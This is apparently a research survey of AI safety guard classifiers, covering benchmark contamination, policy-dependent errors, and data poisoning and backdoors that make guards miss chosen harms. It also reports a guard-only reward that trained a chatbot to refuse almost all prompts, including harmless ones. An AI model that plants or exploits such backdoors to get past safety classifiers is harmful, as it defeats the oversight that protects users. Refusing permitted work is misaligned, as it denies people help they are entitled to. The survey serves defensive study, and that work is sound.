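Some apparent errors are disagreements about policy. BAN-PL, a collection of posts from the Polish site Wykop, labels each post by whether moderators removed it. At the same thresholds, Baszta flagged 5.5% of the safe texts in its own validation data, 10.2% of the harmless items in a cyberbullying test and 85.5% of the posts that Wykop's moderators had left up. Many of those posts are full of profanity and insults, which Baszta's categories cover even though the moderators allowed them.

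Górski and colleagues don't attribute this to the benchmark. An older Polish classifier, Sójka, flagged only 23.0% of the same posts and had a higher F1 than Baszta (0.754 compared with 0.667). Sójka was trained on labels by Polish volunteers, and the definition of harm it learned seems to be closer to the moderators'. An operator would therefore need to know which of the two rules a site follows before choosing a classifier.

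Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which can be counted as safe or unsafe, so the effect of policy is easy to measure. In the Qwen team's own tables, counting that label as safe raised the largest model's F1 on ToxicChat but lowered it on Aegis. Górski and colleagues ran the smallest model on BAN-PL, where it labelled 10,548 of 23,539 posts controversial. Counting those posts as unsafe raised F1 from 0.263 to 0.623, but it also raised the false positive rate from 7.8% to 46.8%. A developer who picked the better setting for each test would report higher scores than any operator could get with one fixed setting.

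Rankings also change with the test. When Zaratiana and colleagues compared seven models, Qwen3Guard came first on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests meant to challenge safeguards, and last on OpenAI's moderation test. NVIDIA's NemoGuard came first on OpenAI's test and sixth on HarmBench. An average over several tests hides these reversals and depends on which tests the developer included.

A test's composition can hide a classifier's weaknesses even when all the labels are correct. Gadzi Język, the main Polish benchmark for both Baszta and Sójka, consists of 520 harmful prompts, about 97% of which fall under crime. Górski and colleagues calculated that a program that labeled every prompt "crime" would score 0.910 on micro F1, a version of F1 that pools the decisions for all categories. Baszta scored 0.927. The same program would also flag every harmless message, but the benchmark contains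 none, so the score doesn't reflect those errors.

### Test items in the training data

PL-Guard is a carefully annotated Polish benchmark with 900 ordinary items and 900 adversarial ones. Górski and colleagues wanted to use it as an independent test, but when they compared it with their training data, they found that the data already contained 899 of the ordinary items and 765 of the adversarial ones. They had added these items as training sources, under tags that included the word "test", and did not notice until they audited their sources.

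On PL-Guard, Baszta had an F1 of 0.997 for telling safe from unsafe text and a false positive rate of 1.0%. On the Polish part of PolyGuardPrompts, none of which was in the training data, its F1 was 0.562 and its false positive rate was 35.7%. The two tests differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure contamination alone, but it shows how badly a contaminated score could mislead a buyer. The team left PL-Guard out of its results.

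The audit checked only for identical text, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing, so it would have missed items with small changes. It found 149 of the 1,000 cyberbullying test items in the training data, and the team removed them before scoring. But the test comes from a larger collection that also supplied training posts, so near-copies may remain.

Oblakov and colleagues also searched for partial matches. They compared runs of words in their test sets with 736,803 texts from the training corpus, and counted a test item as overlapping if it matched a training text exactly or shared enough wording with one.

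- In S-Eval's attack set, a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, 10.0% of the items overlapped, all of them in one category whose public templates were in the corpus.
- Among the Aegis 2.0 test prompts the share was 21.3%, although the team had tried to remove such overlaps before training.
- In a Russian test of prompt injection, where a message tries to override a chatbot's instructions, it was at least 27.1%.

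The earlier clean-up failed partly because, at the stage that supplied most of the corpus, the team deleted only exact matches of at least 40 characters. A stricter rule had deleted too many of the harmless examples designed to resemble harmful ones. Some of the overlap with Aegis may exist because HiveTraceLab and NVIDIA both took prompts from Anthropic's data.

Memorising the overlapping items does not seem to have inflated the scores much. When the team removed 199 exact matches from the Aegis test, F1 went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. When it also removed everything with at least 50% overlap, F1 fell to 0.809. On S-Eval, recall fell from 0.806 to 0.784 without the affected category.

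The calculation is weaker evidence that the model would do as well on unrelated data, because the remaining items share sources and style with the ones removed. It is also almost uninformative about the Russian injection test. The classifier missed only 4 of the test's 4,417 attacks, so its recall could hardly change whichever items the team removed. Oblakov and colleagues say this score should not count as an independent estimate.

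This kind of search misses translated copies. The English version of the injection test contains the same items as the Russian one, but the scan found an overlap of only 0.07%. Many guard-model teams train on translated public data, so they could pass an audit while testing on items their model was trained on in another language.

Outsiders can't run either audit on a private corpus. Górski and colleagues could check only their own training data when they compared Baszta with other guard models. NVIDIA's nine-language guard model is an exception because part of its training data is known to derive from Aegis 2.0 and overlap the Aegis test. It had the highest F1 on the Aegis prompts in HiveTraceLab's comparison, 0.87, but four other models reached 0.86, so the overlap helped little, if at all.

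### Accuracy on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a harmful request as business or research. All nine models with separate scores for the two groups did worse on the new prompts.

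The last column is a rough calculation from the study's published figures. It gives the accuracy each model would have had on the new prompts if its error rates had been the same as on the public ones.

| Model | Public prompts | New prompts | Expected on new prompts at unchanged error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% |
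| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 52% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 27% |

The calculation is needed because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B rarely flags anything, so it does well on harmless prompts and badly on harmful ones. That difference in mix would have cut its score to about 27% even if the new prompts had been no harder. It explains most of Llama Guard's drop, but none of Qwen3Guard's. The published figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 91% of the harmful public prompts and about 30% of the harmful new ones.

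Young suggests that models may have trained on the public prompts, but concedes that the study can't prove it. The new prompts might just be harder, or written in a style the models had not seen. Harder prompts seem to be the larger cause. Young aimed to write prompts without openly harmful wording, and almost every model failed on the ones framed as business requests, with an error rate of 96.8% across all ten models. The ten include models whose poor public scores give no sign of contamination.

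Some of the failures are also open to dispute. One of the study's examples of a disguised harmful prompt asks which security measures protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). Many operators would want a chatbot to answer that. The study reports very high agreement on the labels (kappa 0.89), but people who share a strict policy can agree with each other and still differ from most operators. The new set is also small, but its margin of error of 8.2 points is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop.

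Górski and colleagues provide a cleaner test of how disguising a prompt affects classifiers. The Polish part of PolyGuardPrompts has 810 prompts with a role-play or fictional frame and 915 without, and a similar share of each group is harmful. Sójka's F1 was 8.7 points lower on the framed prompts, while Baszta's was only 1.9 points lower, which is within the range of chance. Baszta's training data included attack-style prompts, and Sójka's had few. This suggests that training on a style of prompt helps a classifier with new prompts in that style, although the difference between the two classifiers narrowly missed statistical significance.

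New test material can also reveal over-blocking, which Young's ten harmless prompts are too few to measure. HiveTraceLab set aside 156 Russian conversations before development and ran the finished classifier on them once. It caught 142 of the 156 attacks but also flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies (56%), compared with 4.3% and 19.3% on the two test sets used during development. These replies continue role-play scenes, a style that was probably new to the classifier. The sample of 71 replies is small, but the difference is too large to be chance.

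### Words that give the label away

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found a simpler reason public tests can be easy. They examined 26 public safety datasets, including Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and two datasets for NVIDIA's guard models. Where possible, they tried to predict the labels with a program that uses only which words and pairs of neighbouring words appear in a text.

Wu and Wei could score this program on 14 of the datasets, where its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.50 is chance level and 1.00 is perfect. They kept items from the same conversation or template together when they split the data, so the program couldn't score well just by recognising near-copies.

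The labels may still be right, because harmful requests do contain different words on average. But this kind of test can't distinguish a classifier that responds to a request's meaning from one that responds only to its vocabulary. If the training data has the same pattern, a classifier that relies on vocabulary will score well on the test, then fail on real messages when a harmless one contains an alarming word or a harmful one avoids such words. Young's business-style prompts are harmful requests that avoid them.

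Baszta often flags harmless text as harmful on HateCheck-PL, a Polish test built to find such mistakes. It was right on only 48% to 61% of the harmless items that quote hateful language to condemn it, and on 51% to 57% of neutral or positive mentions of a group of people.

To avoid this problem in their own data, Wu and Wei used pairs of requests that share most of their words but differ in whether they are harmful. Claude wrote more than 500,000 pairs while a program listed the words that kept appearing on one side, so that later pairs could use them on the other. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered pairs with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Editing cut the difference to 7,377. HaloGuard's paired prompts are based on a similar idea and could have the same weakness.

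### How honest errors can hide tampering

Suppose someone had secretly changed 100 labels from violation to acceptable in the text that Gemini judged again for FutureAGI. If Gemini had reversed all 100, those reversals would have made up less than 1% of its changes, and the team would have had little reason to suspect tampering. A reviewer who checked each direction separately would have had a better chance of noticing. Gemini changed only 341 other labels from acceptable to violation, so the 100 reversals would have been almost a quarter of the changes in that direction.

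Reusing data makes comparisons between datasets less informative. Someone who doubts a label might look up the same prompt in another dataset and find the same label, but that label may have come from the first dataset. Classifiers trained on WildGuardMix may likewise all miss the same altered examples, in which case a developer who uses one of them to check another's data would see no conflict.

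If someone alters a dataset before its maintainer divides it into training and test parts, both parts will contain the false labels, and the classifier will score well by repeating them. An unrelated test might show a drop in performance, but developers are used to such drops and can attribute them to innocent causes, such as a stricter policy, a new style or poor translation. These explanations are usually right, so developers can easily accept one without checking.

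Copies of an altered record are also difficult to trace once someone finds it. A search for its exact text would miss translated, paraphrased and disguised copies, and a converted label may no longer match the one in the original dataset. HiveTraceLab records the original source of each disguised row, so it could find the disguised copies. A developer who merged dozens of datasets without such records might have to discard a whole source to be sure of removing a few bad examples.

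## How much poisoned data does it take to change a classifier?

The amount of poisoned data needed depends on what the attacker wants to change. Making a model worse at everything usually takes a noticeable share of its training data, but planting a backdoor can take far less. In one large experiment, 250 documents among billions of words of clean text were enough. Most of this evidence comes from general-purpose language models, and researchers have published much less on safety classifiers.

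### Three effects

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), groups poisoning attacks by what they do to the model. Some lower its accuracy on all inputs. Targeted attacks change its answers on a small set of inputs, which could make a guard model block harmless questions about one company or religion. Backdoor attacks leave the model behaving normally for anyone who doesn't know the signal that activates the backdoor.

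Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated the first two effects on spam filters in 2008, long before guard models existed. They found that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. A more focused attack stopped victims from receiving particular emails. In a corpus of a million examples, 1% is 10,000 examples.

General damage is the easiest effect to notice. NIST expects developers to detect it because it sharply lowers ordinary measures such as precision, recall and F1. Backdoors are harder to detect this way. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared wrong labels with backdoors on simple image classifiers. Wrong labels visibly lowered accuracy, whereas backdoors worked at least 96.7% of the time and changed accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits by at most 1.15 percentage points. Some of those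 runs altered as much as 20% of the data, so they are a poor guide to the effect of small amounts.

A targeted attack needs to poison only a large enough share of the examples about its chosen subject. NIST notes that the number of altered examples needed to change results for a subgroup is proportional to the subgroup's size. Suppose a corpus of one million examples has only 200 about beekeeping. If an attacker gives 100 of those false labels, half of the beekeeping labels the classifier learns from are wrong, but the error rate of the whole corpus rises by only 0.01 percentage points.

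### The 250-document result

Earlier research on poisoning language models usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Anthropic calls this unrealistic because larger models train on more data, so the attacker would have to supply an enormous amount of text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of the data would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next.

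Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean text, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times. The backdoor was deliberately harmless and made the model write gibberish after a certain phrase.

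The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about the same.

Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smallest model sizes made little difference. Souly and colleagues then tested a wider range of poisoned shares, from 0.1% to 5%, on a single existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, keeping the total amount of data fixed. This time the poisoned behaviour was a switch from English to German. Success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The models rarely switched language when the trigger phrase was absent or replaced by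 a similar one.

Developers usually build guard models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on labelled examples, so the study's fine-tuning experiments are closer to how a classifier is made. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a phrase was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, and experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

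The number 250 doesn't carry over to other behaviours. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool use in a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the study's threshold of 90% success, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. This study also found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but the number needed was several times higher than 250. A developer therefore can't treat 250, or any other published number, as a safe limit.

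### Why clean data dilutes some damage and not other damage

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general loss of quality instead of backdoors. They trained matched pairs of models, one clean and one poisoned, and found that the damage roughly follows a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

In the fitted relation Δ = Cε^a, ε is the poisoned share of the data, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are constants. If the model's errors changed smoothly with ε, a should in theory be 2, and halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number and drifted with model size and training time. The damage still depended on the poisoned share, so adding clean data should reduce it.

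To explain the odd exponent, the team analysed a simplified regression model. Clean examples outweigh poisoned ones when each feature of the data appears in many clean examples, but if a feature appears in only a few, a single poisoned example can dominate what the model learns about it. For one setting of the model, reducing the poisoned share of the data by a factor of 100 reduces the damage by a factor of 100 in the first case but only by a factor of 10 in the second.

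This may help to explain the near-constant count. A backdoor's signal rarely appears in clean data, so clean examples don't counteract the poisoned ones, however many there are. This explanation extends the argument, since Halder and colleagues did not measure backdoors and their exact results apply only to the simplified model.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One set trained models to comply with harmful requests, another to show political bias, and a third to write insecure code under a hidden condition.

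Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, the trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias but not for the backdoor (p = 0.13). The effect was moderate. If the regression used natural logarithms, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for harmful requests.

In Google's Gemma 2 series, by contrast, larger versions were less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the series' training method may have protected the larger models, or that the smallest was unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma 2, the trend after five passes was significant for all three datasets. That result is informative, but excluding the only series that contradicts the trend is bound to make it look more regular than it is.

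The two studies are compatible. Bowen and colleagues held the data constant and changed the model, while Souly and colleagues increased both together in their main comparison. If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, that could offset any dilution by the extra clean text and keep the number of poisoned examples needed about the same.

More recent results are mixed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The paper counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. With one kind of signal, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. With another, it rose only from 2.1% to 10.5%.

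*ToxScreen* (2026) found no steady relationship between model size and vulnerability to poisoning from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that cause misclassification, the results most relevant to guard models, worked nearly every time at 1 and 4 billion parameters and worked well at 7, 12 and 70 billion, but succeeded only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. Many open guard models have between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and within that range size seems to be a poor guide to how easily someone could poison one, so choosing a small classifier is not a defence.

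### What a count means for defence

If an attack needs to poison a certain percentage of the data, a developer can protect a model by adding trustworthy examples or by limiting how much each source supplies. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) recommends the second approach, based on experience with Gmail's spam filter, so that no small group of users accounts for a large fraction of the training data. Cleaning methods that look for unusual examples also suit this situation because, according to NIST, they work better when the poisoned share is fairly large.

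These defences are weaker if an attack needs only a fixed number of examples. A source that supplies only a thousandth of a million-example corpus still contributes 1,000 records. Adding sources may even increase the risk, because altered records could enter through each one.

Spot checks also become less effective as a corpus grows. Suppose 100 records have been altered and a reviewer reads 500 at random. In a corpus of 10,000, the reviewer has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one altered record. In a corpus of a million, the chance is about 5%, and the reviewer would have to read roughly 30,000 records to raise it to 95%. Even then, the reviewer would have to recognise the record as suspicious. For large corpora, it makes more sense to screen every record automatically, restrict who can change the data and track where each record came from.

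*SilentCall* found that the share of poisoned data still matters for concealment, because clean examples keep a backdoor hidden. If poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the bad behaviour starts to appear without the signal, and ordinary testing is more likely to reveal it.

### Results for safety classifiers

*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali et al., 2026) found that a small number of altered training examples could change a safety classifier's verdicts, and that this number was nearly the same regardless of the size of the training set. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) found that altering 1% of the training data could make a jailbreak detector either flag harmless messages or miss harmful ones.

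These findings address the question most directly, and they make it hard to argue that safety classifiers are an exception to the general pattern. One study reports a count and the other a percentage, so their results don't give a single threshold. Neither study shows that anyone has altered the data of a classifier in use.

### What the experiments leave out

Researchers who run these experiments put the poisoned examples into the training data themselves. A real attacker would first need access. Public research discusses several possible routes:

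- Anyone can publish web pages that developers may later collect. Souly and colleagues treat this as a practical threat to the training of general-purpose models, on which most guard models are built.
- Conversations with chatbots can end up in training data, as the logs in WildGuardMix did.
- Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues consider an infiltrated contractor possible, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less.
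- Insiders can change data directly, and crowdsourced labelling gives many people a small amount of influence. A memorandum from the Israeli security institute INSS (2026) discusses both.
- Automated pipelines that generate new training examples can take in material from outside.

Some routes are much harder than others. A stranger can publish a web page but can't easily add data to a corpus that a company's own staff write and label. An insider has that access but is easier to identify afterwards if the company keeps good records.

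Most experiments also skip the review that data goes through before training. A label check like Mistral's could catch many harmful examples falsely marked safe. Bowers and colleagues left exhaustive data review and automated detection of backdoors in the finished classifier to future work. Few experiments have therefore measured how likely altered examples are to get past a careful developer.

Later training could also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly reduced the effect, but they did not test realistic safety training. Hu and colleagues have since tested something close to it, and their backdoors survived three further stages of clean training. General benchmarks did not reveal the problem, as the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

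However, Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens in their main runs, compared with 420,000 in the earlier study's 250-document runs. Some of the effect remained at the lowest amount they tested, roughly 500,000 tokens. There seems to be no published test of whether a backdoor in a general-purpose model survives when a developer turns that model into a guard model. The answer matters because many developers build on the same few base models.

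Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that average success rates over randomly chosen targets hide how hard some targets are to change. An attacker who wants to change one particular verdict may therefore have a much harder task than the average suggests.

### Has it happened?

The best-documented cases of poisoning involve systems that kept learning from the public. NIST lists three such cases. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016, less than a day after users began to corrupt it. Attackers fed misleading samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which then misclassified a family of ransomware. Spammers have also repeatedly tried to skew Gmail's filter. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, all made through false user reports.

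A less certain report, the OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), describes a covert trade in feeding false data to large AI models. Its summary is machine-written and doesn't concern the training data of guard models.

None of NIST's cases involves a guard model's training corpus, and a general web search for poisoning incidents found no confirmed case. This is only weak evidence that no such corpus has been poisoned. Outsiders can't inspect most of them, and a few hundred deliberately false labels would be hard to distinguish from the accidental errors already in the public corpora.

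There are also reasons to think such attacks are rare. A published corpus normally changes only when its maintainer releases a new version, so attackers can't keep adjusting their input as they could with Gmail. Someone who only wants to get a harmful request through can more easily disguise it, since most open guard models in Young's tests missed the majority of newly written, disguised requests. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants a reliable way past a classifier that is otherwise hard to fool, or who wants the classifier to block a particular subject for everyone who uses it.

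## Who relies on these classifiers, and how far would a fault reach?

Companies use guard models to filter live conversations, clean training data, reward chatbots during training and grade them afterwards. The same mistake does different damage in each use. If a guard model fails to recognize a type of harmful message, using it as a live filter lets those messages through, but using it as a reward signal can teach a chatbot to write them.

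Company documents and research papers show that all four uses exist. No public report seems to describe harm traced to a fault in a guard model's training data, so one has to infer the likely consequences from how each system works.

### Live filtering

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, offers two services built on Llama Guard 3. AI Gateway sits between an application and whichever company's chatbot model it uses. Customers choose whether to check prompts, replies or both, and whether to ignore, flag or block each category of harm (Liao, *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*). Firewall for AI initially checked only prompts (Radwan and Deschamps, *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*).

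If Llama Guard 3 had learned to classify a certain kind of harmful request as safe, every Cloudflare customer who relied on it would be exposed at once, whichever chatbot they used. Cloudflare could fix the fault for all of them by replacing the model. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless question, the user gets an error message and the question never reaches the chatbot.

Llama Guard 3 misses many unsafe replies even without a hidden fault. NVIDIA's hosting page compares it with Llama Guard 4 on Meta's own test of chatbot replies. The figures imply that Llama Guard 3 caught about 65% of unsafe replies in English and 45% in seven other languages. Cloudflare lists the same seven as supported. Customers would struggle to notice a planted blind spot among so many ordinary misses.

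The settings around the model matter too. Cloudflare's firewall gives each analysis two seconds, then relies on whatever checks have finished, so an unsafe prompt may pass because Llama Guard was slow. Mozilla.ai's software for one of NVIDIA's guard models instead treats a missing verdict as a failed check, according to *Nemotron Content Safety*. On one of Cloudflare's interfaces, AI Gateway logs its verdict on a streamed reply but doesn't block the reply. A customer who overlooked this could wrongly believe the filter was stopping unsafe replies.

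The firewall logs verdicts but not the text of prompts. This protects users' privacy, but a customer who saw a sudden rise in blocked prompts couldn't read them in the logs to find out why. Cloudflare supplies Llama Guard "as-is" and makes customers responsible for the results.

The data company Snowflake also uses Llama Guard 3, in an optional feature that checks a language model's reply before an application receives it. Groq runs models for other companies, and its *Model Deprecation* records that it replaced Llama Guard 3 with Llama Guard 4 in June 2025, then withdrew Llama Guard 4 in March 2026 and recommended OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Customers had 28 days' notice of the first shutdown and 23 days' of the second. A host can therefore retire a faulty model quickly, but its customers have little time to test the replacement.

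Companies that run their own filters can use a toolkit such as NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog*, which lets them combine NVIDIA's safety models, community models and outside services. A fault in one of these models would reach only the companies that had switched it on, but each company would have to find out about the fault and replace the model on its own.

ROOST gathers open safety models and provides two tools, Coop and Osprey, that can act on their outputs. Ponak explains that Shieldstral's scores can send content to human reviewers in Coop, while its yes/no decisions can trigger automatic enforcement in Osprey. A false alarm in Coop takes up some of a reviewer's time, but in Osprey it could remove a harmless post.

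Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as the social network Bluesky, according to ROOST. Osprey is a general rules engine, so that figure doesn't show how many of those events, if any, a guard model checks.

### Cleaning training data

NVIDIA used a guard model to remove potentially illegal or harmful text from the training data of Nemotron 3 Nano, a general-purpose language model. According to the model card, the guard was based on Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained on the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset v2, NVIDIA's newer name for Aegis 2.0. A dataset of about 34,000 samples, labelled mainly by twelve people in the United States, therefore influenced what a much larger model could learn from. The guard was probably not the only check, because the card also mentions scanning for child sexual abuse material.

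A few harmful documents that get past such a filter may matter little, but if the guard misses a whole category, the new model could learn from all the text in it. The filter would also be a poor defence against poisoning, since a poisoned document can look harmless. For example, there is no particular reason a content classifier would flag the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used.

False alarms are harder to notice when a guard filters training data than when it filters live traffic, because users can complain if a live filter blocks them but can't tell which documents were left out of a model's training. Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 1% of them harmful, and a guard that misses 10% of harmful items and flags 4% of harmless ones. It would remove 900,000 harmful documents, leave 100,000 behind and throw away 3.96 million harmless ones. If the wrongly removed documents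 were mostly about sexual health, for example, the new model would be worse at answering questions on that subject. To fix this, the developer would have to go back to the unfiltered data and train again.

### Rewarding a chatbot during training

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment that used Qwen3Guard to help score answers from a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B.

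The Qwen team compared two scoring rules. The guard-only rule gave one point if Qwen3Guard judged both the chatbot's reasoning and its final answer safe, and zero otherwise. The hybrid rule started from a separate model's rating of how helpful the answer was, then capped the score at −10 if Qwen3Guard found the reasoning or the answer unsafe, and at −5 if the chatbot refused.

The chatbot wrote eight answers to each harmful prompt. The team dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since these gave the chatbot no contrast to learn from. The team then tested the trained chatbots on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. The last column below shows results from a separate test of general answer quality, judged by GPT-4.1.

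| Chatbot | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals | Win rate for answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning: original | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Without reasoning: guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Without reasoning: hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| With reasoning: original | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| With reasoning: guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
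| With reasoning: hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The guard-only chatbot became safe by refusing almost everything. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the version without reasoning must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones. The hybrid rule avoided this and still made the chatbot much safer. However, with reasoning switched on, it modestly lowered the chatbot's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, from 55.9 to 51.2.

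The measured safety gain depends on which model judges the answers. For the hybrid chatbot without reasoning, WildGuard flagged 1.9% of the answers as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B flagged 13.5%.

A fault in the guard could do more lasting damage here than in a live filter. If the guard gave the top score to one kind of harmful answer, training would make that answer more common, and the chatbot would keep giving it even after the developer replaced the guard. False alarms would train the chatbot to avoid harmless subjects. The experiment shows how strongly a badly chosen reward can change a chatbot, but the refusals came from the scoring rule rather than from bad labels.

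### Judging other models

Safety benchmarks often send a chatbot harmful prompts and have a guard model judge the replies. NVIDIA's *Safety Harness Evaluations* describes two such tests. The one based on Aegis 2.0 requires NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard V2 as the judge, and the one based on WildGuardMix requires WildGuard. Each judge was trained on the same collection that supplies its test.

If a judge misses a kind of harm, a chatbot that produces it scores higher than it should, and a buyer may choose that chatbot. If the judge raises too many false alarms, developers can improve their scores by making chatbots refuse more.

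Some benchmarks reduce their dependence on any one classifier. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots that look up documents before answering, counts a reply as unsafe if at least two of Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flag it. A fault in one classifier then changes the result only where the other two disagree. But the three don't cover the same harms. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate and sexual content, so it may well pass a reply that leaks personal data, and the reply would then count as unsafe only if both of the others flagged it.

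MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses a group of models as the judge for its AILuminate benchmark. According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons combined open safety classifiers and fine-tuned the group. It keeps the exact membership secret so that developers can't use the same group as a filter and earn a perfect grade. Liao writes that organisations like MLCommons use Llama Guard to evaluate models, but outsiders can't confirm that it is part of the official judge. MLCommons does offer offline testing with tools such as Llama Guard, according to its *Technical Users*.

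The first version of AILuminate grades a chatbot by comparing its violations with those of reference models. If the evaluator that flags violations is too strict with every model, the effect partly cancels out. If it misses a type of harm, the error doesn't cancel in the same way, because that harm goes unflagged in the chatbot and the reference models alike. According to MLCommons, the same evaluator also supports a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, so one fault could affect both benchmarks.

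The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) runs a safety test whose prompts and judge follow the harm categories of Llama Guard 4, as QCRI's *LLaMA Guard 4* describes. This shows that the classifier's taxonomy has spread, but the judge may not be Llama Guard 4 itself.

*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) warns that guard models may misjudge a reply that refuses a request but then helps with it. It also cites research in which altering only the judge's instructions changed the share of replies it labeled harmful. A surprising benchmark result may therefore come from the judge's settings rather than a fault in its training data.

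### When a guard model's judgements come back to it

A guard model can help produce the data, rewards or scores that people later use to assess it or its successors. For example, Qwen models labelled data for Qwen3Guard, and models trained on one half of that data corrected the other half. A mistake common to both halves can survive this correction because the correcting models have learned it too.

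Suppose, in an invented case, that a corpus labels requests for help with forging prescriptions as safe. The mistake could spread like this:

1. A guard model learns the rule from the corpus. When a developer uses it to clean a chatbot's training data, it leaves in texts about forging prescriptions.
2. The developer uses the guard as a reward signal, and it gives full marks to answers that help with the forgery.
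3. The guard grades the finished chatbot and counts those answers as safe.
4. The developer has the guard label examples for its successor, which learns the same rule.

The scores would look good throughout because they all measure agreement with the same wrong labels. A person who read the answers, or a judge model trained on unrelated data, could expose the mistake.

According to NVIDIA's documents, a guard trained on Aegis 2.0 filtered the training data for Nemotron 3 Nano, and the company also lists Aegis 2.0 among the datasets for that model's safety evaluation. NVIDIA's evaluation tool requires a judge trained on Aegis 2.0, but it isn't clear whether the company used this tool for Nemotron 3 Nano. If it did, the filter, the test questions and the judge could all have missed harms that Aegis 2.0 covers poorly, such as threats.

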